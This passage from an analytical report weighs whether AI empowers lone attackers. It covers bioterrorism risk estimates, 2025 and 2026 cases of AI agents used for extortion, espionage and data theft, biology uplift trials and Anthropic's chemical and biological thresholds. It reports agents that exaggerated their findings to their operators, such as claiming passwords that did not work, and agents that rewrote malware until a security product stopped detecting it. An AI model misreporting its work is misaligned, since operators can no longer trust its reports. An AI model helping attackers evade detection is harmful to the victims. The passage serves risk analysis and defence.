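Both calculations treat everyone who has the capability as alike. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the people who gain a capability through AI would be more dangerous than those who already have it. Someone who could release a plague today, he writes, probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such people seldom want to kill strangers at great risk to themselves. A "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers can carry out a school shooting but cannot make a pathogen. The years of training required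 have therefore happened to screen out people like him.

Amodei fears that AI will remove the filter. He imagines a model guiding an ordinary person through a difficult process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. The loner would then have the virologist's ability without being the kind of person who usually completes a virology degree.

If specialists are less likely than the general public to want to commit mass murder, the risk would grow faster than the number of people with access. Suppose that one specialist in ten million wants to commit mass murder, compared with one person in a million in the general population. The expected number of would-be mass murderers is 0.01 among 100,000 specialists and 100 among 100 million ordinary people. The number of people with access has grown a thousandfold, but the expected number of would-be mass murderers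 among them has grown ten-thousandfold.

Some people have had both the skill and the wish to kill. Amodei names Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins, the army scientist the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. He also concedes that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to count against his claim that skilled people rarely want to kill. He argues that if an attack takes great skill, the people who succeed will be skilled, however few skilled people want to kill. He predicts that once such attacks no longer take skill, many less able people will attempt them, as they already do with crimes that need little ability.

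The most detailed attempt to quantify this suggests the opposite. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the AI policy institute GovAI estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic. He put the share of people who would try to make a virus for this purpose at about 0.3 per million per year among laboratory biologists with doctorates. His estimate was a tenth of that, 0.03 per million, among people with science or engineering degrees, and 0.01 per million among everyone else who could afford the equipment.

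These two views may be compatible. Amodei is writing about the wish to kill, while Righetti's rates are for choosing a virus as the means. That choice probably occurs to few people who have never worked in a laboratory, but AI could change this by making the method look feasible. Righetti seems to allow for this, since he doubles the rates for non-specialists in a scenario where AI gives them much better help.

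In that scenario, the number of people able to carry out the attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the yearly chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance rises less because most of the newly capable people come from groups that Righetti thinks are less inclined to try. If Amodei is right, the chance should rise more. Nobody has the data to settle this, because it depends on what unskilled people would do with an ability they have never had.

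### How many people want mass death?

Researchers who study human extinction have written far more about weapons than about who would use them, as Émile Torres complained in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016). *Agential Risks*, a longer paper by Torres from the same year, asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth has a "doomsday button". Anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die.

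Very few known actors meet both conditions. States want to survive. Al-Qaeda wanted to change the world, not kill everyone in it, and even suicide bombers usually die for a group they want to survive. Torres identified some remaining candidates among radical environmentalists, apocalyptic believers and people with private grievances, and thought the last group was probably the largest. The two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 had also put propane bombs in a cafeteria with 488 students in it, but the bombs failed to explode. Torres thinks the two would have pressed the button. That is a guess, since people who hate their school don't necessarily hate humanity, but they had certainly planned to kill many more people than they did.

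Organised groups have occasionally had such aims. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* lists apocalyptic belief, despair about the environment and the wish to end all suffering as possible motives. It also notes that Aum sought a machine to cause earthquakes. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, conclude that several violent groups have been interested in ending humanity but have fallen far short of the capability to do it.

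The argument about superempowered individuals only needs people willing to cause far less harm than extinction. Al-Qaeda would fail Torres's test, yet it carried out the September 11 attacks. Bostrom's list of motives for destroying a city includes revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity, none of which requires a wish for everyone to die. The number of willing people falls as the harm grows, so any estimate of that number has to be for the scale of harm being discussed. The rarity of people who want extinction is no reason to dismiss an attack that would kill thousands, and the number of mass shooters is a poor guide to how many people would release a disease that might kill their own families.

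Recorded attempts to obtain weapons are the closest thing we have to a count of people who want mass harm. Righetti cites a database of violent non-state actors that records 581 attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Individuals acting alone made 48 attempts to obtain a biological weapon, and 10 of them succeeded. Not all of these attempts show a wish for mass death, because some biological agents, such as the poison ricin, are better suited to killing one person than a crowd. If we apply Righetti's rates to all of the about 220 million people in his three groups, two or three people a year would spend at least a month trying to make a virus to start an epidemic.

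Bostrom replies to those reassured by the small numbers that some fraction of humanity will choose any action, however self-defeating. Amodei adds that even an extremely rare motive has to appear only once. Both points are true, but we can't infer from them how large the fraction is. If one person in 100 billion tried each year, giving the capability to all eight billion people on Earth would produce only one try about every twelve years, and most tries would fail. The case for worry depends on the fraction being close to Righetti's figure, and there is little evidence that it is.

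### Patience and accomplices

A person can want mass death without being willing to spend a year trying to cause it. Amodei calls this gap between wish and action the best objection to his argument, and one he has rarely heard. He writes that biological attacks may not appeal to violent people because the disease could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many killers have. Months of careful work may also take more patience than most disturbed people have.

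Righetti tried to measure that patience using past terrorist plots and a survey of specialists and forecasters, and as a rough check he looked at how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. He estimates that of every 100 attackers who put in a month of work, about 32 would last three months, 16 six months and 8 a year. So an AI system that helps only people who persist for a year would help few novices. To make a large difference, a system would have to get novices to a result within three to six months.

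Amodei answers that ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. He also thinks that tastes in violence change unpredictably. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and often copied famous predecessors, while mass shootings became more common from the 1990s, and he sees no technological reason for the change. The present lack of interest in biological attacks may therefore not last. Copying also undermines the assumption that holders act independently, because one famous attack could raise the number of attempts for years.

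Needing accomplices reduces the risk further, because an attacker has to find willing people and any of them may talk. Righetti cites a study by Smith and colleagues in which lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for members of terrorist groups. Much of the protection we have had may therefore come from the number of people an attack requires, and AI would weaken it if a model could do the accomplices' work. The accomplices also don't all have to start out wanting mass death, as most of Aum's members did not.

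### One figure for success

The table above gives everybody the same 1% chance of success, but in any real group the chances would vary. Righetti thinks about 20% of laboratory biologists with doctorates could make a virus as complex as influenza under good conditions, compared with 1% of science and engineering graduates. Persistence matters just as much. In his survey, the median estimate of a graduate's chances was 0.8% after three months of work and 7% after a year. The few who last a year therefore account for 63% of the graduates' expected successes.

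A single figure can also make success look too unlikely, because someone who can pass the first stage of an attack is more likely than average to pass the second. If 10% of people can manage each of two stages, and they are the same people, then 10% can complete the attack, but multiplying the two figures would give 1%. For this reason, Righetti raised his estimates for the later stages, especially for novices.

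Not knowing whether a method works at all has the opposite effect and lowers the chance of seeing an attack. Take the table's 100 million holders, of whom 100 try each year. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the method never works for anyone, and a 10% chance that it works one time in ten. The average success rate is still 1%, and the expected number of attacks is still one a year. But the chance of at least one attack in a year falls from 63% to about 10%, because all 100 tries fail if the method doesn't work.

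That is a reason to be cautious about claims that an attack is nearly certain. It doesn't justify complacency, because if the method does work, there will be ten attacks a year, and by then it may be too late to take the capability back.

Righetti is very uncertain about his estimate. In the scenario with much better AI help, his 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists and five "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate prediction) reviewed his work, and their median estimate was 0.6%, not far below his 1.0%. Their agreement gives his estimate some support, but they used the same model and lacked the same data.

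### Defences that improve with use

The calculation also assumes that nobody learns from an attack. Suppose that attacks start at an average of one a year, and that after each one governments halve the success rate of later attempts. The average wait for the next attack then doubles each time, from one year to two, four and eight. Over 15 years we would expect about four attacks instead of 15. Airline hijacking followed roughly this pattern after 2001.

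Defenders can learn even more from failed attempts, because there are so many of them. If attempts start with a 1% chance of success and each failure lets defenders cut that chance by a twentieth of its current value, the expected number of successes is 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2, over all future attempts. The chance of ever seeing a successful attack would be at most about 18%, however many people tried. This is the strongest argument that wide access could be tolerable.

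Defenders can learn from failed attacks only if they notice them, and the police learned nothing from Aum's botulinum attacks because they never noticed them. Attackers learn too. Bostrom expects that once somebody had used a nuclear weapon that was easy to make, people everywhere would think of doing the same.

How much learning helps depends on the weapon. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as closing when protection against it becomes affordable, which may never happen for some weapons. Amodei thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up with hackers if they invest enough. He is more pessimistic about biology, because a disease spreads by itself while detection, vaccines and treatment require quickly organising huge numbers of people. Sotos also doubted that medicine would catch up. The first successful attack with a contagious disease could kill millions of people before anyone could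 learn from it.

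## What AI has changed for lone hackers and small criminal groups

The evidence that AI makes individuals more powerful is strongest in hacking. It is also unusually detailed, because a company that runs an AI model can see what users ask for and what the model does. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its programming tool, Claude Code, works as an agent, meaning that a user sets a goal and the model runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step on its own. Most people use it to write software, but criminals and spies have used it to break into networks.

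### The 2025 cases

In the summer of 2025, one criminal used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threatened to publish it unless they paid. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign targeted at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code helped break into the networks, used the stolen financial records to estimate how much each victim could afford, and drafted ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000. A criminal gang would once have divided this work among several people.

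Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude agents did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

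Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. The agents often exaggerated, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret, so the operators had to check everything. But the campaign used a commercial model and mostly free, widely available security tools. The group's own contribution was the software that coordinated the agents. Very little of this required a state, and Anthropic expected others to copy it.

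### The 2026 cases

Other attackers did copy this way of working. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found spies, criminals and political activists working this way, some of whom used free software that does much of the coordinating. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had seen, so they show what some attackers can do rather than what is typical.

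The clearest example of a superempowered individual is a French-speaking "hacktivist" (a hacker with a political cause) who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month on stolen access to Claude that other customers paid for. The stolen data included donor and member lists, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records from a political campaigning platform, some of which listed people's political opinions. The hacktivist then combined this material with tens of millions of records from earlier breaches, creating the kind of register that secret police once needed a large staff to keep. It was put online as a search engine, where anyone could look up people linked to the targeted movement by name.

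Several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it, worked on a larger scale. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate breached a software supplier and obtained data from about 200 of its customers. At an energy company, the hackers claimed they could remotely control the current in home car chargers. This is the closest any of these cases came to physical harm, but the only evidence for it is the hackers' own claim.

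A third operation involved Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in Changsha, two of whom were undergraduates studying computing. One was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company. The group's AI agents searched for "zero-days", flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about, and kept working while the hackers were away. One search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and some of the material the hackers collected matched Chinese intelligence priorities. Whether that makes the students agents of the state is a separate legal question.

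The fourth operation very probably did belong to a state. Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard, a group the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation concentrated on Ukraine and on companies that make military drones. When a security product detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote the software until the product no longer detected it.

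| Attacker | People | Targets | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist, 2025 | 1 | At least 17 organisations | Medical, financial and personal records; ransom demands of up to $500,000 or more |
| Chinese state group, 2025 | Not published | About 30 organisations | A handful of break-ins, including at government agencies and major technology companies |
| French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 | 1 | 42 organisations | Access to at least 14; 12 to 26 gigabytes of data; a public search engine for exposing people |
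| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Several | Total not published | More than a terabyte from one victim; customer data taken through software suppliers |
| Chinese-speaking group with two students, 2026 | Several | About 50 organisations | Student records, access to a retailer's live systems, citizens' records from a government agency |
| Russian espionage group, 2026 | At least 1 | More than 20 organisations | Mail from at least 8 organisations, drone technology, more than 300,000 national identity records |

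Anthropic concludes that criminals and states now have access to the same capabilities and differ mainly in what they want. The number of targets in the table supports this, since one hacktivist attacked more organisations than the Russian group did. But agents make it easy to attack many targets at once, and the targets were not equally hard to break into. Getting into a third of a list of political websites and their suppliers is easier than getting into a third of a list of defence ministries.

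### The study of 832 accounts

Individual cases can't show whether attackers in general are becoming more capable. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for a trend in 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match the user's activity to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques.

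The researchers gave each of the 832 accounts a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the researchers say better detection may explain part of the rise. They also saw more users asking for help inside networks they had already entered, and fewer asking for help with building tools beforehand. Users seeking help inside networks were still a minority. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move from one machine to another within a victim's network, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

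An attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that skill is no longer a strong indicator of how dangerous an AI-assisted attacker is.

This is weaker evidence of equality than it appears, partly because the score adds a mark for the model's contribution to a mark for impact. A beginner who relies on the model for everything probably gets a high mark for the model's contribution, while an expert gets a high mark for impact, so the total could hide a large difference in the damage they do. Guru and colleagues also warn that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. An account can score highly for working malware that its owner never used.

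The sample also includes only people who used Claude, whom Anthropic caught, and who left enough evidence to classify. The most skilled hackers are probably the best at avoiding all three, for example by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Leaving them out would make skill look less important than it is. The study does show that many people with modest skills now attempt things that used to distinguish experts.

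### Evidence from outside Anthropic

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes how AI gave a Russian-speaking individual or small group the reach of a large team but not its skill. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, this attacker, who had low to medium skill, used at least two commercial AI models to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. All the devices had basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. When the AI's plans failed against well-defended networks, the attacker could not fix them and moved on to easier victims.

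By the autumn, one hacker's AI agents could improvise in a way that Amazon's attacker couldn't manage in February. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports on a Chinese-speaking hacker whom the security researcher Snorre Fagerland watched at work. With instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, the hacker sent agents against more than 1,200 websites, and they broke into over 100. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. At one large company, the agents failed at the obvious entry point, searched for related systems, and found a subtle flaw in one after hours of trial and error. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly thirty years, was impressed.

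The damage was less impressive than the technique. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, and two of the named victims, the farm equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja, played down the harm. But the campaign cost only about $5,000, or roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per success. At that price, a hacker makes money if the average victim yields more than $50, so it becomes worth attacking organisations that no skilled criminal would have bothered with. The previous section calculated the number of attacks by multiplying the number of people with a capability by the share who try, but in hacking one person can now make a thousand attempts.

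Google found criminals taking up work once done mostly by intelligence agencies and specialist firms. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports the first zero-day attack tool that the company believes criminals developed with AI, which they planned to use against many victims at once. Google told the software's maker about the flaw, and that may have stopped them. The criminals' own mistakes probably also got in the way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). States are also using AI to extend the lead they already had. Google found Chinese and North Korean state groups using it to look for flaws, one of them by sending thousands of repetitive requests.

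Governments have published much less. In November 2026 Switzerland confirmed its first five cases of attacks carried out with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Five cases are too few for a meaningful success rate, but the confirmation comes from a government rather than a company that sells AI or security products. The same month, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described one operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries. The operator stole emergency dispatch records in Taipei and collected data from organisations in three countries, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026).

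The widest independent count is *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website built by the security writer Daniel Miessler. It lists 289 reported attacks with known or suspected AI use from January 2023 to 17 November 2026:

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI carried out some of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

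The rise in the last column, from 16% of attacks in 2025 to 45% in 2026, fits the move towards more autonomous attacks that Anthropic and Google both describe. The totals are less informative, because many of the early entries are frauds with cloned voices or faked video calls, which most people wouldn't call hacking. Miessler's site grades only 146 of the 289 cases as confirmed, and only 57 have two or more independent publishers. Miessler also warns that the site counts only what people noticed and wrote up. Interest in AI attacks grew quickly in 2026, so some of the increase may come from investigators looking harder. A companion article, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026), counts 154 free AI hacking tools, which suggests that the number of people able to try is growing, whatever the true number of attacks.

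### What states still have

The lone hackers of 2025 and 2026 meet the earlier tests of numbers and independence for a superempowered individual. They fall far short on scale, because their attacks led to theft, exposure and extortion. No case in Anthropic's September report involved mass casualties or lasting physical destruction.

In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that wiped machines around the world and cost companies about $10 billion by the White House's estimate. But individuals could also do costly damage long before AI. In 2000 a student in the Philippines wrote the ILOVEYOU worm, which spread by email to millions of computers and caused damage estimated in the billions of dollars, mostly because so many people used the same software and opened the same attachment. AI has added the ability for one person to carry out many skilled break-ins at once,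 each tailored to its victim.

These hackers may have been able to cause destruction even though they didn't. Extortionists want money, and someone who can copy a company's database can often delete it. The hacktivist even tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would let the intruder back in. Someone with the same access who wanted to do harm could disable a hospital's computers. Causing a blackout or an explosion is harder because it usually takes knowledge of particular industrial equipment. Russian state hackers spent months inside Ukrainian electricity companies' networks before cutting off power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015, and engineers restored it within hours.

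That kind of patience is one advantage states keep. The Chinese state group of 2025 apparently passed its access on to other teams, which could stay in a network long after the first break-in. A lone hacker has to earn a living and has no colleague to take over the work. AI agents narrow this gap because they can keep notes on a campaign and resume it weeks later, but somebody must still want to pursue the same target for years.

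States also have a use for what they steal. The Russian group combined guest records from hotels with data from the guests' devices to identify Ukrainian officials and drone makers. It spent several days working out the design of a drone's vision system, which is valuable to a country at war with Ukraine. A criminal with the same files could sell them or demand a ransom. AI can sort hundreds of gigabytes of documents for anyone, but a private person has no army or foreign ministry to act on them.

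Early access to the strongest models is a less certain advantage. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and all the hackers in its September report used its weaker ones. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days while trying more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Restricting a model can therefore keep it from criminals for a while. But the advantage belongs to the developer and those it trusts, not to states in general. The Russian and Chinese state groups used the same models as the criminals.

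These cases support a narrower version of Anthropic's claim. AI has closed so much of the gap in labour and ordinary technical skill that the quality of an attack is no longer a good clue to who carried it out, but a gap remains in what attackers can do with a network after getting in.

### How far defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Google's AI system Big Sleep looks for flaws in software, and another of its systems, CodeMender, repairs them. Guru and colleagues expect capable AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will be able to find mistakes before releasing a program. A repair protects everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately.

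After a software flaw is found, attackers can exploit it on any system that has not yet been repaired. In October 2026, researchers using AI found two flaws, both about ten years old, in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA at first saw no attackers using them. Five days later it had confirmed attacks, and it gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit but had not sped up defence. Yang thinks this could be temporary, since AI may eventually install repairs by itself without interrupting the website.

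Attackers also move faster once they are inside a network. An AI-assisted intruder at an internet provider compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). A security team that waits for a person to read an alert will often be too late to stop an attack this fast, so the defence has to be partly automatic.

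Much of the available protection is ordinary security work. The attacker Amazon reported gave up on networks with up-to-date software and no open entry points. *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) found that old systems and weak security were still central to attacks that used AI to increase their scale. Banks and large technology companies can afford to fix such weaknesses quickly. A small clinic or a town's water company often has no one assigned to do this, and when a break-in costs $50, attackers no longer have much reason to leave it alone.

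## What AI has changed for biological weapons, missiles and drones

A hacker's weapon is software, so an AI model that writes and runs software can do most of the hacking. Diseases, missiles and drones are physical, so somebody has to make them and get them to the victims, and knowing how is only part of that job.

### Six barriers

An attacker who wants to build such a weapon has to get past six barriers. AI lowers some of them much more than others.

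| Barrier | What the attacker needs | How far AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A plan that would work | A great deal, because models can explain research and write software, though they also make confident mistakes |
| Materials | Ingredients, parts and equipment, some of them controlled | With finding suppliers and doing paperwork, but not with the goods themselves |
| Hands-on skill | Practice with the organism or the machine | Somewhat, by suggesting why an attempt failed |
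| Production | Enough of the product, at a steady quality | With planning, but not with space, money or staff |
| Delivery | A way to reach the victims | A great deal for missiles and drones, whose guidance is largely software, and less for biological agents |
| Secrecy | Months without anyone noticing | By replacing accomplices who might talk, although the developer of a commercial model can see what users ask |

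AI can help people look for materials, as in one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European-made goods, and to write enquiries that concealed who would use them. This help was clerical, and the manager still needed a supplier willing to sell.

An attacker has to get past all six barriers, so removing just one has a limited effect. If each barrier stops half of the people who reach it, about 1.6% get past all six. If AI removed the design barrier completely, that figure would only double, to 3.1%. Moderate help with several barriers does more because the gains multiply. If AI let 90% of people past three of the barriers instead of 50%, about 9% would get through all six, nearly six times as many as without its help.

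The main barrier to building a nuclear weapon has for decades been getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not designing the bomb. Between 1964 and 1967, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore had a few young physicists with no access to secrets design a bomb from published sources, and their design was credible. Producing the material takes reactors or large enrichment plants, which are expensive and hard to hide, and AI cannot make them compact enough for a small cell to run. A private group would have to steal the material or get it from a state, so it would still depend on a state at some point.

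Biological weapons require no material that is as easy to control as enriched uranium. Many of the supplies have ordinary medical uses, and a small amount of a living organism can be grown into a large amount. Keeping these weapons out of private hands therefore depends more on the hands-on skill, or tacit knowledge, needed to make them, so it matters a great deal whether AI can replace that skill.

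### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on that point comes from an experiment in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Righetti, whose estimates of the risk of an epidemic appear above, is a co-author. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

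The participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modeled how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, so participants had to work out the procedure and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The AI group used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

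AI gave no uplift on the main measure, which was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

AI did seem to help people get further before they failed. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that far. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

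The transcripts suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine work such as growing cells, but for the DNA task they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, errors a beginner is unlikely to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

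Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, so the trial can't settle much. The researchers had planned it assuming success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The trial also left out several barriers that a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing.

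Less reassuringly, more than half of the people who had the internet but no AI learned to grow human cells, a piece of tacit knowledge that scientists traditionally pick up from a mentor. The researchers had expected this task to be much harder.

The trial's biggest limit is the age of the models. Most of it ran on models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which were several generations old by December 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They point out that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors with genetic sequences, where many of the beginners in their trial got stuck.

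### Trials on paper and on computers

Studies that don't involve a laboratory have found larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) compares the trials since 2023. In 2024, neither an exercise with 15 small teams nor an Anthropic trial with 30 experts found significant uplift. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of written plans for obtaining a biological weapon, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it.

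In 2026, researchers gave 57 beginners eight sets of biosecurity tasks to do on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The AI group used Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Opus 4 and other models of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, where AI made almost no difference. The different results therefore probably have more to do with the tasks than with the models. A fourfold improvement can also leave most answers wrong, for example if accuracy rises from 5% to 20%.

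The review also suggests that people with some expertise may gain more from AI than complete beginners. Somebody with university-level training can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, and an expert in a neighbouring field can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. If so, trials with beginners miss part of the risk.

A trial from November 2026 used a newer model but is too small to add much. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection asked a few beginners to write plans for reconstructing a virus, some with help from its Beam model and others with help from Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection concluded that neither model gave beginners material help. But one participant's result was far out of line with the rest, and the trial didn't compare either model with a search engine. None of these studies put beginners in a laboratory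 with a model from late 2026.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Without such a trial, much of the public evidence about current models comes from their developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, defines two levels of chemical and biological danger:

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it.
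- CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

CB-1 is therefore the threshold that matters most for superempowered individuals. CB-2 describes organisations that already have money and staff, although it also matters for private groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money but put the wrong scientist in charge.

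Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, largely as a precaution. It says it can't be fully confident either way, and its automated tests all ran on computers. On a set of virology questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts had averaged 0.22. It also exceeded the company's threshold on two long tasks about obtaining a pathogen. These scores make it plausible that the model has reached CB-1, but they don't prove it, because the models of mid-2025 already beat experts on tests of biological knowledge and still gave the beginners in the laboratory little help.

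For CB-2, Anthropic relied more on people. Biology experts used the model to develop attack scenarios and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. A score of 4 would mean advice comparable to a world-leading expert's, and no expert has yet given that score to any of the company's models. Anthropic also asked a group of its science fellows to design a new or enhanced agent, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

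The model was too optimistic, presented guesses as established figures, and sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. It also kept proposing the same design regardless of the instructions. People who knew enough to challenge the model caught these errors, but others carried them into their plans, and a lone beginner is the least able to catch them.

The judgement on CB-2 has become harder. Anthropic decided that the earlier Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 was also below the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some results from tests in which teams had 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem. Most participants in both scenarios said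 they could not have finished without the model. Graders estimated that matching the teams' reports without AI would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such documents in detail, agreed with the decision but asked what result would have changed it. If each model is only modestly better than the last, a company can approve every one without noticing how much they have improved overall. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz also objected that the company had narrowed CB-2 in August to cover only the replacement of scarce human experts. A model that made new weapons possible in some other way might not count.

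*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside researchers, likewise accepts the conclusion but criticises the method. The decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. One rated the model 0, while the other two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. With so few experts, adding one more could noticeably change the result. The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had let outsiders check its conclusions about chemical and biological risk.

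Both thresholds describe what a model can do with its safeguards removed or relaxed, but most users never get access to such a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version, Fable, has strong biology safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos.

### Five cases involving working scientists

Tests measure what people could do with AI. For what they actually do, the most detailed public source is Anthropic's September report, which describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development:

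1. A platform gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In May 2026 Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and they planned to do the work at a military research institute.
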